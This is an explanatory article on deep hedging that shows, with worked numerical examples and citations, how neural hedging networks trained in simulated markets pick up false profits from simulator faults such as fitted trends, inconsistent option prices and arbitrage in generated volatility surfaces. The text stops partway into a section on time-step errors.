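# How neural hedging strategies exploit faults in simulated markets, and how to test for it

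## How a neural network learns to hedge in a simulated market

Hedging means taking a second position whose gains offset the losses of a first. Banks, insurers, pension funds and energy companies hedge large transactions daily, according to the University of St. Gallen news article *New AI method for hedging finance market transactions* (2026). In deep hedging, a neural network chooses the trades. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method.

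The network usually trains on simulated prices, and a simulated market can offer profits that the real market does not. When it does, the network learns to collect those profits as well as to hedge, so its results in the simulator overstate how well it hedges. How this happens depends on the training objective and the source of the prices.

### Options, delta and the risk that remains

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price, the strike K, on a set date, the maturity T. If the share price at maturity, S_T, is above the strike, the option pays the difference. Otherwise it pays nothing, so the payoff is max(S_T − K, 0). A call with a strike of 100 pays 10 if the share ends at 110. A bank that has sold the call has a short position in it. The bank collects a premium at the start and owes the payoff at maturity. Its possible loss is unlimited because the share price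 can rise without limit.

The seller can offset this risk by owning some of the share. Suppose the share costs 100 today and will cost either 110 or 90 tomorrow, with interest at zero (as in all the examples here). The seller buys half a share for 50, using 5 of her own money and 45 of borrowed money. If the share goes to 110, her half is worth 55, which repays the loan and covers the option's payoff of 10. If it goes to 90, her half is worth 45, which repays the loan, and the option pays nothing. So 5 is enough in both cases, however likely each is. The size of the hedge, which traders call delta, is the change in the option's value divided by the change in the share's, here (10 − 0)/(110 − 90) = 0.5.

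The Black-Scholes model, the textbook theory of option prices, extends the same trick to continuous time. It assumes that the share price moves without jumps and with constant volatility, and that anyone can trade at every instant for free. Delta is then the derivative of the option price with respect to the share price. For a call at zero interest the formula is

Δ = N(d₁), with d₁ = ln(S/K)/(σ√τ) + σ√τ/2,

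where N is the cumulative normal distribution, σ the yearly volatility and τ the time left in years. With the share and the strike both at 100, a volatility of 20% and 30 days left, delta is 0.51. If the share has climbed to 105 with 15 days left, delta is 0.89, and the seller has had to buy another 0.38 of a share along the way.

Real sellers trade at intervals, and between trades the hedge stays fixed while delta changes. The 30-day option above is worth 2.29. If the share jumps to 104 the next day, the option gains 2.54 but the seller's 0.51 of a share gains only 2.05, so she loses about 0.49. If the share drops to 96, she loses about 0.52, because her holding loses more value than the option does. If the price stays at 100, she gains 0.04, because the option has one day less to run. Her result therefore depends on how much the share moves, even though she has hedged against its direction.

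Trading more often shrinks this error, but every trade costs money, so past some point the seller only replaces hedging losses with trading costs. A hedge that is certain to cover the option is too expensive to be practical. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1995 theorem by Soner, Shreve and Cvitanić that, in a Black-Scholes market with proportional trading costs, the cheapest portfolio sure to cover a call costs as much as the share itself. Buehler, Murray and Wood write in *Deep Bellman Hedging* (2022) that, in practice, traders adjust the model's prices and hedges by their own rules of thumb. Deep hedging aims to replace those adjustments with an explicit optimisation.

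### Training the network

Let Z be the position's payoff at maturity. For a short call, Z = −max(S_T − K, 0). In the 2018 paper, the liability has the opposite sign. Training repeats the following steps.

1. A simulator generates a batch of price paths. In the main 2018 experiment each path covered 30 days of daily trading in a share and a variance swap, a contract that pays according to how much the share fluctuates. The prices came from the Heston model, a standard model in which volatility itself varies at random.
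2. On each day of each path the network receives the state of the market and its own current holding, and outputs a new holding. The state in that experiment was the logarithm of the share price and the current variance. The current holding matters once trading has a cost, because the cost depends on how far the new holding is from the old one.
3. At maturity the program adds up the final gain on each path, G = Z + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − C. Here δₖ is the holding after the trade on day k, Sₖ the price that day and C the total cost of trading.
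4. A risk-adjusted objective turns the gains of the whole batch into one score.
5. The program computes the gradient of the score with respect to every weight in the network, moves the weights a little in the direction that improves the score, and starts again with new paths.

The last step works because the score depends on the gains, the gains depend on the holdings, and the holdings depend on the weights. Each of these functions has a derivative almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the score with respect to the weights. The networks can be small. Buehler and colleagues used two hidden layers of 17 units, with separate weights for each day, and batches of 256 paths. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) used four layers of 56 units and 400,000 training paths to hedge a 63-day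 call.

The network receives no delta or other correct trade to imitate. The final gain does not separate money made by offsetting the option from money made through a lucky trend in the share price.

Write U for the score, with higher values better and U(0) = 0. The best score that any permitted strategy can reach with position Z is

U*(Z) = sup over δ of U(Z + Σ δₖ(Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − C).

Training is a search for the strategy that attains this value. The value can also be used to price the option. A seller should ask for the premium p that leaves her as well off with the short option as without it, which means U*(Z + p) = U*(0). For the scores below, adding cash to a position raises its score by the same amount, so p = U*(0) − U*(Z). The term U*(0), the value of having nothing to hedge, is at least zero because never trading scores zero. Buehler and colleagues include it in their price because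 some hedging instruments may have a positive expected return, which can make U*(0) positive.

### Entropic utility and CVaR

Two scores recur in this literature. The first is entropic utility,

U(X) = −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λX)],

where X is the final gain, E the average over outcomes and λ the degree of risk aversion. Consider a strategy with four equally likely gains: −4, −1, 1 and 8. Its average gain is 1. At λ = 0.5 the four exponentials are 7.39, 1.65, 0.61 and 0.02. They average 2.42, the logarithm of that is 0.88, and the utility is −1.76. The loss of 4 supplies most of the sum, and the gain of 8 hardly enters it. Since not trading scores zero, training at this λ steers away from the strategy. At λ = 0.1 the same four outcomes have a utility of +0.12, and training steers towards it.

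The second score is CVaR, short for conditional value at risk. CVaR at level α is the average loss in the worst (1−α) share of outcomes. Smaller is better, so U(X) is −CVaR, and a negative CVaR stands for an average gain. The same four outcomes give these values:

| Level α | What counts | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | the loss of 4 | 4.00 |
| 50% | the losses of 4 and 1 | 2.50 |
| 25% | both losses and the gain of 1 | 1.33 |
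| 1% | everything except the top 1% of outcomes | −0.93 |

At a level of 95%, only the worst 5% of outcomes count, so a high level means strong aversion to risk. A level near zero gives almost the plain average. Some authors label the same quantity by the share of outcomes they keep, and write 5% where others write 95%. The 2018 paper uses both labels. *Deep Bellman Hedging* instead uses a parameter λ and multiplies losses by 1 + λ, so a level of 95% corresponds to λ = 19.

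The CVaR level changes which kind of strategy training favours. François and colleagues point out that CVaR at a low level rewards gains as well as penalising losses, so it does not match the aim of keeping the hedging error small.

The two scores also respond differently to size. Doubling every outcome in the example moves CVaR at 1% from −0.93 to −1.86, a better score, but moves entropic utility at λ = 0.1 from +0.12 to −1.11, a worse one. Under CVaR, a strategy that scores better than not trading scores even better at twice the size, so only trading costs or explicit limits stop it from growing. François and colleagues cap the network's borrowing at 100, the initial price of one share, reasoning that real traders cannot borrow without limit. The cap also limits how large a profitable purchase can grow.

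In the Heston experiment, the standard model price of a 30-day call, which is its average payoff under the simulator's probabilities, was 1.69. The premium needed to bring CVaR down to zero was higher, at 1.94 for the 50% level and 3.49 for the 99% level. At 50%, the network's holdings and hedging errors were very close to those of the model's own delta hedge. At 99%, the network's average result was worse, but its extreme losses were smaller.

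### Real frequencies and martingale probabilities

The close match with the model hedge depended on a choice that is easy to overlook, namely which probabilities generated the paths.

In the earlier example, a share priced at 100 moves to either 110 or 90. If it rises 60% of the time, it is worth 102 tomorrow on average, so buying it brings an expected gain of 2. These real frequencies are called the statistical measure, P. If each outcome is instead given a probability of 50%, the average is exactly 100 and buying the share has no expected gain. Probabilities with this property are called a martingale measure, Q. Both outcomes remain possible under Q, and only their weights change. (Applying the same reweighting to whole simulated paths is one of the remedies for false profit.) The average payoff of the call is 6 under P and 5 under Q. The hedge worked out earlier cost 5, so the average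 under Q is the right price for the call, even though the share actually rises 60% of the time.

The measure also changes what the network learns. Suppose a seller of the call maximises entropic utility with λ = 0.1. Under Q the best holding is half a share, and before counting the premium she ends at −5 whether the stock rises or falls. Under P the best holding is 0.70 of a share, which leaves her at −2.97 after a rise and −7.03 after a fall. The extra 0.20 of a share is purely a bet on the biased coin, and she would hold exactly the same amount if she had never sold the option. The bet is worth U*(0), which is 0.20 here. It is reasonable at her level of risk aversion if the coin really is biased, but if the 60% is a mistake, she has added risk to her hedge for no reward.

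Buehler and colleagues set up their 2018 experiments under a martingale measure, and they prove that under such a measure U*(0) = 0 for a family of scores that includes both of those above. When no instrument has an expected gain, no strategy that trades them has one either, and trading costs can only reduce the result. A risk-averse score never exceeds the expected gain, so no strategy can score higher than the zero from not trading. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover a known hedge in a market where trading has no expected profit, but not how it would behave in a market where trading has one.

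*Deep Hedging* (2018) notes that a network could equally be trained under the statistical measure, and later work did this. In a follow-up, Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) start from simulators fitted to real market data. This adds realism, since a hedge should prepare for moves as often as they really happen, but the simulators also reproduce the average returns of the historical period. The S&P 500 index of American shares had risen over the ten years before they wrote. They observe that such a record makes owning shares and selling puts (options that pay when prices fall) look like a winning strategy to a learning algorithm.

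### Why the paths come from a simulator

The historical record is too short to replace the simulator in training. Ten years of daily data is about 2,500 observations. A large market quotes hundreds of options each day, with different strikes and maturities, and the network would have to learn from those observations how their prices move together. The shortage is worse in deep hedging, which trains on whole paths. Ten years contain only 40 separate stretches of 63 trading days, and CVaR at 95% over 40 paths would depend on the worst two. François and colleagues trained on 400,000 paths, which amount to 100,000 years of trading. *Adversarial Deep Hedging* (2023), by researchers outside Buehler's group, also cites the limited historical data as a difficulty for the method.

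Some algorithms train without a simulator. The one in *Deep Bellman Hedging* uses only historical data, which it does by learning the value of a portfolio from one day to the next instead of scoring whole paths. The paper acknowledges that the coverage of the historical scenarios limits the result, and that people still have to watch for abrupt changes in the market.

Most of the work therefore relies on one of two kinds of simulator. The first is a formula with a handful of parameters, which the researcher sets by hand or fits to past prices. The second is a neural network trained to produce realistic paths, such as a generative adversarial network, in which another network is trained to tell the generated paths from real ones. Buehler and colleagues tried both kinds in 2021. Their formula-based simulator, fitted to the EURO STOXX 50 index of European shares, produced 100,000 paths of 30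 days, with a full set of option prices for each day.

The training procedure uses only the simulated paths, so it is the same for any simulator. The 2018 paper presents this as a strength, and it does make the method flexible, because the same code can learn to hedge in any market that someone can simulate. It also makes the simulator the network's only source of information about the market. The usual out-of-sample test does not change this, because its paths are new draws from the same simulator.

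The simulator of François and colleagues is a typical example. They fitted a formula for daily returns to S&P 500 data from January 2016 to December 2020, which gave an average return of 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year, compared with an interest rate of 2.66%. All 400,000 training paths and 100,000 test paths are simulated with that average. If the true average for the coming years is 5% a year, neither the training nor the test will reveal the error.

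## Riskless profit, statistical arbitrage and risk premium

The 15% average return in that simulator makes buying shares a favourable bet, but the buyer still loses on many paths. A simulator that also includes option prices may allow a combination of trades that does not lose on any path. Such a combination almost certainly results from a fault in the simulator, whereas a favourable bet may also exist in the real market.

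### Static arbitrage

Suppose a simulator quotes a call with strike 100 at 5.0, and a call on the same share with the same maturity and strike 105 at 5.5. These prices contradict each other, because the 100 call always pays at least as much as the 105 call and yet costs less. A trader who buys the 100 call and sells the 105 call collects 0.5 today. Her total gain then depends on where the share ends:

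| Share price at maturity | Received on the 100 call | Owed on the 105 call | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 103 | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 105 | 5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 120 | 20 | 15 | 5.5 |

She makes at least 0.5 whatever the final price is, so no martingale measure exists in this market. Under any probabilities, the average payoff of the 100 call is at least that of the 105 call, so their prices of 5.0 and 5.5 cannot both be average payoffs. Traders in a real market would buy the 100 call and sell the 105 call until the prices moved, but the opportunity remains in a simulator whose prices do not react to the network's trades.

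Static arbitrage is the simplest case of what Buehler and colleagues (2021) call classic arbitrage. A classic arbitrage is any strategy that costs nothing to start, has no chance of losing money and has some chance of making money. The strategy may trade every day.

The same paper includes a lemma that no finite strategy is optimal if the simulator offers an arbitrage, the objective is based on a strictly increasing utility function, as entropic utility is, and trading has no limits or costs. Adding one unit of the arbitrage to any strategy leaves the gain no lower on every path and makes it higher on some, so the score rises. The improved strategy can be improved again in the same way, without end.

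With the two calls, the score has no upper limit, since each extra pair adds at least 0.5. The published proof's conclusion that the score always grows without bound is too strong. Consider a free lottery ticket that pays 10 half the time and otherwise nothing. At λ = 0.1, the entropic utility of n copies of the ticket is −10 log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻ⁿ), which rises with every copy but never reaches 6.93. The proof drops a term for the paths on which the arbitrage pays nothing, and that term keeps the score bounded here. The lemma still holds, because no finite number of tickets reaches the limit. CVaR at 95% falls outside the lemma. It is zero for any number of tickets, since the worst 5% of outcomes all pay nothing, but it rises with each pair of calls, whose gain of 0.5 is certain.

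A network cannot hold an infinite position, because its weights are finite. In practice, it increases the position until it reaches a limit, further trades cost more than they earn, or training ends. With a limit of 1,000 contracts in each option and no trading costs, it would hold 1,000 pairs and make at least 500 on every path. A profit that large makes it hard to see the difference of a few units between a good hedge of one call and a bad one. Without a limit, the pricing formula p = U*(0) − U*(Z) is also undefined, because both terms are infinite.

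### Statistical arbitrage

Traders used statistical arbitrage before theorists defined it. *Generalized Statistical Arbitrage Concepts and Related Gain Strategies* (Rein, Rüschendorf and Schmidt, 2020) traces it to the pairs trading of the mid-1980s. A pairs trader picks two shares whose prices have usually moved together, waits for a gap to open between them, then buys the one that has fallen behind and sells the other short. The trade makes money on average but can lose. Several formal definitions followed, and they differ on which trades count as statistical arbitrage.

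Buehler and colleagues (2021) state the loosest of these definitions, which counts any strategy with a positive expected gain as statistical arbitrage. Buying the biased share from the earlier example, which rises from 100 to 110 with a probability of 60% and otherwise falls to 90, therefore qualifies.

*Statistical Arbitrage and Securities Prices* (Bondarenko, 2003) uses a stricter definition, under which a zero-cost strategy must have an expected payoff that is positive overall and nonnegative in each final state of the economy. For a single share, each final state is a final price. Buying the biased share fails the second condition because the buyer loses 10 whenever the price ends at 90.

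A strategy can meet Bondarenko's condition and still lose if different paths lead to the same final price. Suppose a share starts at 100 and moves up or down by 10 on each of two days, with a 60% chance of rising on the first day and a 50% chance on the second. A trader holds one share on the first day and is short one share on the second. If the price rises twice or falls twice, her two results cancel. If it rises and then falls, she makes 20, and if it falls and then rises, she loses 20. Both of these paths end at 100, but the first has a probability of 30% and the second 20%. She therefore makes 4 on average when the final price is 100, and breaks even at the other final prices. Her profit comes from knowing that the price trends upward only on the first day. If the chance of a rise were 60% on both days, the two paths would be equally likely and no strategy in this market would meet Bondarenko's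 condition. A steady upward trend, however steep, therefore does not allow statistical arbitrage in his sense.

Rein and colleagues unify these definitions by sorting all possible outcomes into groups and requiring a strategy to have a positive average gain overall and a nonnegative average gain within every group. If every path is its own group, only classic arbitrage qualifies. Grouping paths by final price gives Bondarenko's definition, and putting all paths in a single group requires only a positive expected gain. Bondarenko showed that no statistical arbitrage exists if the ratio between martingale and real probabilities depends only on the final price. He also stated the converse, but Rein and colleagues construct a two-step market with six paths in which it fails. The converse does hold in complete markets, where trading can reproduce every payoff.

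Deep hedging research mostly defines statistical arbitrage relative to the objective. François and colleagues take their definition from Assa and Karai (2013): a strategy with no starting capital is a statistical arbitrage if it is strictly less risky than doing nothing under the chosen risk measure. In the notation used here, its score U is above zero. Buehler and colleagues use the same idea when they say a market has statistical arbitrage if an empty portfolio has positive value, U*(0) > 0. From here on, "statistical arbitrage" means a strategy that meets this definition but can lose money.

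François and colleagues treat statistical arbitrage as another name for the "good deals" of Cochrane and Saá-Requejo (2000), who used the term for a different problem. They wanted to narrow the range of reasonable prices for an option that trading cannot replicate exactly. Ruling out classic arbitrage alone leaves a very wide range, so they also ruled out trades with an implausibly high Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Later work generalised the approach. *Hedging under generalized good-deal bounds and model uncertainty* (2016) describes the valuation rule as keeping only those martingale measures under which adding new derivatives to the market creates no good deal. This literature assumes that real markets offer no good deals, but a simulator fitted to past prices may not satisfy that assumption.

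The definitions classify the three example trades differently:

| Trade | Cannot lose | Bondarenko | Positive expected gain | Entropic utility above 0 (λ = 0.1) | CVaR at 50% below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the 100 call, sell the 105 call | yes | yes | yes | at any size | yes |
| Long on day one, short on day two | no | yes | yes | at small sizes | no |
| Hold the biased share for a day | no | no | yes | at small sizes | no |

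### When a positive expected gain produces a positive score

One direction always holds. Since a risk-averse score never exceeds the expected gain, a strategy with a positive score has a positive expected gain.

The other direction depends on the score. For entropic utility, the score of a small position εX is approximately

U(εX) ≈ ε E[X] − (λ/2) ε² Var(X).

As the position size ε shrinks, the expected gain falls in proportion to ε and the risk penalty in proportion to ε², so the gain exceeds the penalty when ε is small enough. At λ = 0.1, one biased share scores −2.69, but a fifth of a share scores +0.20. Proportional trading costs do not change this if the expected gain is positive after costs, because they shrink at the same rate as the gain. Under entropic utility, then, U*(0) is normally above zero exactly when some strategy has a positive expected gain.

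Buehler and colleagues note an exception in a footnote. Suppose a share follows the Black-Scholes model with a downward trend. Selling it short has a positive expected gain, but the expected exponential utility is minus infinity, however small the position, because very large price rises are not rare enough to offset the exponential penalty. The network might not learn this, since any finite batch of simulated paths has a finite average utility, and a small short position can still look worthwhile in training.

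Under CVaR, taking a smaller position does not help, because halving a position halves its CVaR. Buying the biased share for one day has a negative CVaR only at levels below 20%. At higher levels the CVaR is positive for a position of any size, despite the expected gain of 2, so U*(0) = 0. A longer horizon raises this threshold. If the trader repeats the same bet on 100 independent days, she makes 200 on average with a standard deviation of 98, and the CVaR stays negative up to a level of nearly 95%. A simulator with a modest daily trend can therefore contain a lot of statistical arbitrage over a few months even if it has none over a day.

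Nearly identical trades can also be classified differently. François and colleagues examined the difference strategy, the learned hedge minus the standard delta hedge, as a separate trade. When the hedge was trained at the 20% level, the trade made 1.371 on average and had a CVaR of −0.807, which makes it a statistical arbitrage. At the 50% level it made 1.370 on average, but its CVaR was 0.071, so formally it was not one. Both trades combined a high average profit with a large potential for extreme losses.

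*Fundamental theorem of asset pricing with acceptable risk in markets with frictions* (2020) distinguishes ordinary good deals from scalable ones, which remain good deals at any size. It questions whether assuming a market has no good deals is realistic, and assumes only that it has no scalable ones. Under entropic utility, any trade that can lose becomes unattractive at some size, so only classic arbitrage is scalable. Under CVaR, every good deal is scalable because doubling the deal doubles its score. A position at the maximum allowed size is therefore not proof of riskless profit.

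### Risk premium

A simulator can also offer a favourable bet because the real market does. Shares have earned more than cash over long periods, and the usual explanation is that investors demand a reward for holding something that can fall sharply. Selling puts is similar, because the seller insures others against a fall in the market, and insurers generally charge more than they expect to pay out. Such a risk premium can be a statistical arbitrage under the definitions based on expected gain or on U*(0), even if the simulator reproduces the market perfectly.

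In talks in 2025 and 2026, Hans Buehler called statistical arbitrage an economic fact. He reported that naive training on S&P 500 data from 2015 to 2025 yields a strategy that buys the index, sells puts and ignores the derivative it should hedge. In the 2022 Risk.net podcast *Hans Buehler on the data science behind deep hedging*, he had described the same behaviour in a machine with an empty portfolio, a case later used as a test. According to the podcast's introduction, the strategy would have lost heavily in 2022, when American share indices fell.

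The strategy's error is mostly one of false precision. The simulator fixes the index's average return at its historical value, and training treats that value as known. The index did rise over those years, and a risk premium for holding it probably still exists. The losses of 2022 do not refute that, since the premium is compensation for the risk of such losses.

The historical average return is a poor guide to the expected return. If yearly returns are independent and have volatility σ, the standard error of their average over T years is σ/√T. With a volatility of 20% and ten years of data, this is 20/√10, or about 6.3 percentage points a year. A measured excess return of 10% then has a 95% confidence interval of about −2% to 22%. Using daily prices does not reduce this error, because the average logarithmic return over ten years depends only on the first and last prices. Daily prices do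 improve the estimate of volatility, whose standard error is about 0.3 points with ten years of daily returns. Reducing the standard error of the average return to one point would take 400 years of data. François and colleagues fitted their 15% average to five years of data, which gives a standard error of about nine points at the same volatility.

An error of this size can turn a good bet into a bad one. As Buehler and colleagues note, entropic utility with normally distributed returns reduces to the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. If the simulator's average excess return is μ, the network invests the amount μ/(λσ²) in shares. If the true average is m, this investment is really worth

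μ(2m − μ)/(2λσ²) per year,

which is negative whenever the true average is less than half the simulated one. With μ = 10%, σ = 20% and λ = 0.01, the network invests 250, and in the simulator the bet adds 12.5 to the score. If the true average is 5%, it adds nothing. If it is 3%, the bet takes away 5, although shares still have a positive expected return.

The mistakes do not cancel out over many records, because the network bets most when the estimate is too high. Suppose the true average is 5% and each of many simulators takes its average from a different ten-year record. Someone who knew the true figure could add 3.1 to the score. The network's bets would add an average of 8.1 in the simulators but lower the score by 1.9 in the real market. Repeating a bet does not correct the estimate behind it. A trader who buys the share with the 60% chance of rising on 100 separate days has about a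 2% chance of losing overall, but if the share is really as likely to fall as to rise, her chance of losing is 46%.

Average returns from selling puts are even harder to estimate, because they depend on rare events. Suppose a seller collects 0.5 each month and pays out 60 in a crash, which has a 1% chance of happening in any month. She loses 0.1 a month on average. Yet 30% of ten-year records would contain no crash, and in those records she gains 0.5 every month. A simulator that reproduced such a record would show a riskless profit, although the real trade loses money on average. Economists call this the peso problem, and Bondarenko says researchers can test his restriction even on samples distorted by this problem. The S&P 500 record from 2015 to 2025 is less extreme, since it includes the crash of early 2020 and the fall of 2022.

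A hedge should not be used to earn a risk premium, even a real one. Mikko Pakkanen, one of Buehler's co-authors, explains in a talk abstract published by Imperial College London that an upward trend in the training paths leads the algorithm to over-hedge, because it trades for extra return as well as protection. Over-hedging may breach the trading desk's mandate, and it performs badly if the trend has ended by the time the algorithm is in use. A bank that wants to own the index can buy it openly and set a limit on the position.

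Most of the documented cases are bets of this kind. The network of François and colleagues could trade only a share and cash, and on any day the simulated share could do better or worse than cash, so every position in it could lose. Buehler and colleagues generated the option prices in their formula-based simulator with a method that rules out static arbitrage. They then found new probabilities for the same paths under which no trade had an expected gain after costs. Such probabilities cannot exist if some trade makes money after costs with no risk of loss. Riskless profit requires prices that contradict each other, as those of the two calls do. Both simulators would have passed a check for such contradictions, even though the networks trained in them learned to speculate.

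## How faults in a simulator become profitable trades

A false trend is the easiest fault to exploit, because the network only has to buy and hold. Exploiting other faults requires more elaborate trades, some of which carry almost no risk inside the simulator.

### A trend copied from a lucky record

Buehler and colleagues illustrate the effect of a trend in a market with a single share. The share rises by 5% a year on average, with a volatility of 15%, and the network can trade it daily for 30 days. If the share starts at 100, buying one share on the first day and holding it makes 0.60 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Under entropic utility with λ = 0.01, the formula μ/(λσ²) used earlier gives a best position worth 222, which adds 0.66 to the score over the 30 days.

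If the true trend is zero and the simulator copies its average return from T years of data, the error in that average has variance σ²/T. The false profit then averages 1/(2λT) a year, regardless of volatility. With λ = 0.01 and ten years of data, that is 5 a year. In the real market, the same position lowers the score by an average of 5 a year.

Most simulators estimate more than one number from historical data. The formula-based simulator of Buehler and colleagues predicts each day's share return and option volatilities from those of earlier days, with coefficients fitted to European data. Even if real returns are unpredictable, the fitted coefficients differ slightly from zero by chance. The network can then buy when the coefficients predict a rise and sell short when they predict a fall. Before trading costs, each coefficient in the equation for the share's return adds another 1/(2λT)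 a year on average. Twenty coefficients fitted to ten years of noise would typically produce a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of about √(20/10), or 1.4, compared with 0.33 for the 5% trend above.

Trading costs determine which of these bets remain profitable. Buehler and colleagues prove that a market has no statistical arbitrage if and only if the expected gain from trading any instrument never exceeds the cost of the trade. For the share that rises or falls by 10 and has a 60% chance of rising, at λ = 0.1, a cost of 1 per share cuts the best holding from 0.20 to 0.10, and a cost of 2, which equals the expected gain, cuts it to zero. A 5% annual trend earns about 0.02 a day on a share at 100. If buying costs 0.10, a purchase held for one day loses money on average, but one held for six days or more makes money. A strategy can therefore profit from a false trend even when costs make daily bets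 on noise unprofitable.

### Option prices that contradict the share's movements

In another example, Buehler and colleagues simulate a share with no trend and 15% volatility, but price its options at an implied volatility of 20%, which is the volatility at which the Black-Scholes formula gives those prices. They point out that selling puts and calls and delta hedging them with the share is then an effective statistical arbitrage.

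The Black-Scholes price of a one-year call with the share and the strike both at 100 is 100 × (2N(σ/2) − 1). At a volatility of 20%, this is 7.97. At 15%, the share's actual volatility, it is 5.98, which is also the cost of replicating the call. The seller collects 7.97, spends 5.98 on the hedge and makes a profit of 1.99.

To do this she uses the delta for 15% volatility, which means starting with 0.53 of a share. If she could trade continuously, she would make 1.99 on every path, and the trade would be a classic arbitrage. With daily trading, her result also depends on the size of each day's move. Relative to the steady profit, she gains or loses about

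½ΓS²(σ²/252 − r²)

each day, where r is the day's return and Γ is the rate at which delta changes with the share price. These errors average zero, and over the life of an at-the-money option with n trades in T years their sum has a standard deviation of approximately

σS√(T/(8n)).

For daily trading over one year this is 15/√(8 × 252), or 0.33. For weekly trading it is 0.74.

With daily trading, the average profit is six standard deviations above zero. If the errors are roughly normal, the seller makes about 1.1 on average even in the worst 1% of outcomes. The CVaR at 99% is therefore −1.1 per call, and a network trained to minimize it would sell as many calls as its limits allow. Moderate trading costs do not prevent this. Hedging one call daily means trading roughly 550 worth of shares over the year, so a cost of 0.1% takes about 0.55 of the 1.99 average profit.

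A seller who hedged with the delta for 20% volatility, the level implied by the option prices, would also never lose if she traded continuously. Her gain would still average 1.99, but it would range from almost nothing to 3.49 depending on the path. The network receives neither delta, but training favours the one for 15% volatility because it makes the gain steadier.

A check for static arbitrage would not detect this fault. All the options come from one formula with one volatility, so their prices agree with each other, and only the later movements of the share contradict them. (Buehler and colleagues remove the profit by reweighting the simulated paths.)

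Real option sellers may also earn a premium on average, but they do not know the future volatility. If it turned out to be 30%, replicating the call would cost 11.92, and the seller would lose 3.96 on average. A simulator that fixes volatility at 15% on every path includes the premium but omits the main risk that the premium compensates for.

### Option surfaces that contradict themselves

A simulator with many options needs a price for every strike and maturity on every simulated day. Researchers usually store these prices as a grid of implied volatilities, called an implied volatility surface. A neural network can learn to generate surfaces that look like real ones, but the prices may still be inconsistent, as in the earlier example where a call with strike 105 cost more than a call with strike 100. Violations of two other consistency conditions are harder to see on a surface.

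The butterfly condition requires call prices of the same maturity to be convex in the strike. Suppose that calls with strikes 95, 100 and 105 cost 7.5, 5.2 and 2.5. The prices fall as the strike rises, as they should, but the middle price is higher than the average of the other two, which violates convexity. A trader buys one 95 call and one 105 call, sells two 100 calls and collects 0.4. At maturity this combination, called a butterfly, pays nothing if the share ends below 95 or above 105, and up to 5 in between, so she gains between 0.4 and 5.4 in total. The cost of a butterfly divided by the square of the gap between strikes approximates the probability density of the final share price at the middle strike, under a martingale measure. A negative cost would therefore imply a negative probability.

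Under the calendar condition, with interest rates at zero, a call must cost at least as much as a shorter-dated call with the same strike. Suppose the implied volatility at strike 100 is 30% for three months and 20% for six months. The calls then cost 5.98 and 5.64, so a trader who sells the shorter one and buys the longer one collects 0.34. If the share is below 100 after three months, she owes nothing. If it is above 100, she can deliver a borrowed share for 100 and later use her own call to replace it for at most 100. She keeps at least 0.34 either way.

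Both conditions have a version in terms of total variance, w = σ²τ, where σ is the implied volatility and τ the time to maturity. Let k be the logarithm of the strike divided by the share price. The calendar condition is that w must not fall as τ rises at fixed k. In the example it falls from 0.0225 to 0.0200. The butterfly condition at each maturity is

(1 − kw′/(2w))² − (w′²/4)(1/w + 1/4) + w″/2 ≥ 0,

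where w′ and w″ are the first and second derivatives of w with respect to k.

The w″ term makes this condition sensitive to small bumps. *Latent Flow Matching for Arbitrage-Aware Implied Volatility Surface Generation* (Bajalica, Ben Tahar and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 32 strikes between 80% and 120% of the share price. With strikes that close together on a flat 20% volatility surface, raising one at-the-money option's volatility by about half a percentage point violates the condition at a one-month maturity. At one year, 0.04 of a percentage point is enough.

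Bajalica and colleagues trained their generator on 1,000 daily surfaces of S&P 500 options from 2020 to 2023, penalizing calendar and butterfly violations. Its surfaces passed the team's tests at a substantially higher rate than those from several competing generators. *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) gives similar figures for a diffusion model, a type of generator that turns random noise into a surface step by step.

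| Surfaces | Share with no violation found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Latent flow matching, with penalties | 90.8% | Bajalica and colleagues |
| Diffusion model, with penalties | 88.5% | *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* |
| Diffusion model, without penalties | about 25% | *Arbitrage-Aware Probabilistic Multi-Step Forecasting of Implied Volatility Surfaces* |

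According to the diffusion study, the surfaces in its training data probably contain small violations themselves. The researchers attribute most of the violations they detected to noisy quotes, prices recorded at slightly different times and interpolation errors. For each surface from the penalised model, they calculated the correction needed at the worst grid point. This correction averaged 15% of half the typical gap between buying and selling prices, so a trader who paid that gap could not usually have profited. The largest was 240% of half the typical gap.

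The danger therefore depends on the simulator's trading costs. If trading is free, the network can profit from every violation, however small. With realistic costs, it can profit only from the large ones, which are rare, but it is trained on a great many surfaces. If one surface in 1,000 offers a profit larger than the costs, about 3% of 30-day paths contain at least one such surface.

Some models do worse without pricing theory. On data from 9 March 2020, *Meta-Learning Neural Process for Implied Volatility Surfaces with SABR-induced Priors* (2025) found significant butterfly violations in a network that had learned only from market data, but none in a version that had also learned from SABR, a standard option-pricing model. *Controllable Generation of Implied Volatility Surfaces with Variational Autoencoders* (2025) checks the generated surfaces and adjusts them if necessary, while *Hedging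 option books using neural-SDE market models* (Cohen, Reisinger and Wang, 2022) builds the no-arbitrage conditions into the generator.

A surface can pass the test and still contain an arbitrage. *Latent-Space No-Arbitrage Geometry of Generative Models for Implied Volatility Surfaces* (2026) notes that checking the two conditions on a finite grid rules out all static arbitrage only if prices also behave properly at and beyond the grid's edges. The choice of penalty matters too. The model in *Forecasting implied volatility surface with generative diffusion models* (2025) trains with a simpler penalty based on the convexity of the implied volatilities themselves, so its developers test the finished surfaces against the exact butterfly condition.

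### Time steps and clipping

The code that advances a simulation from one time step to the next can also create false profit. Bénézet, Nefzaoui-Blanchard and Pulido (2026), in *Error analysis for the numerical approximation of the quantile hedging problem*, analyse a case where the network's reported cost is too low. In quantile hedging, the hedger accepts some risk of failure and looks for the cheapest strategy that covers a payoff with a chosen probability p.

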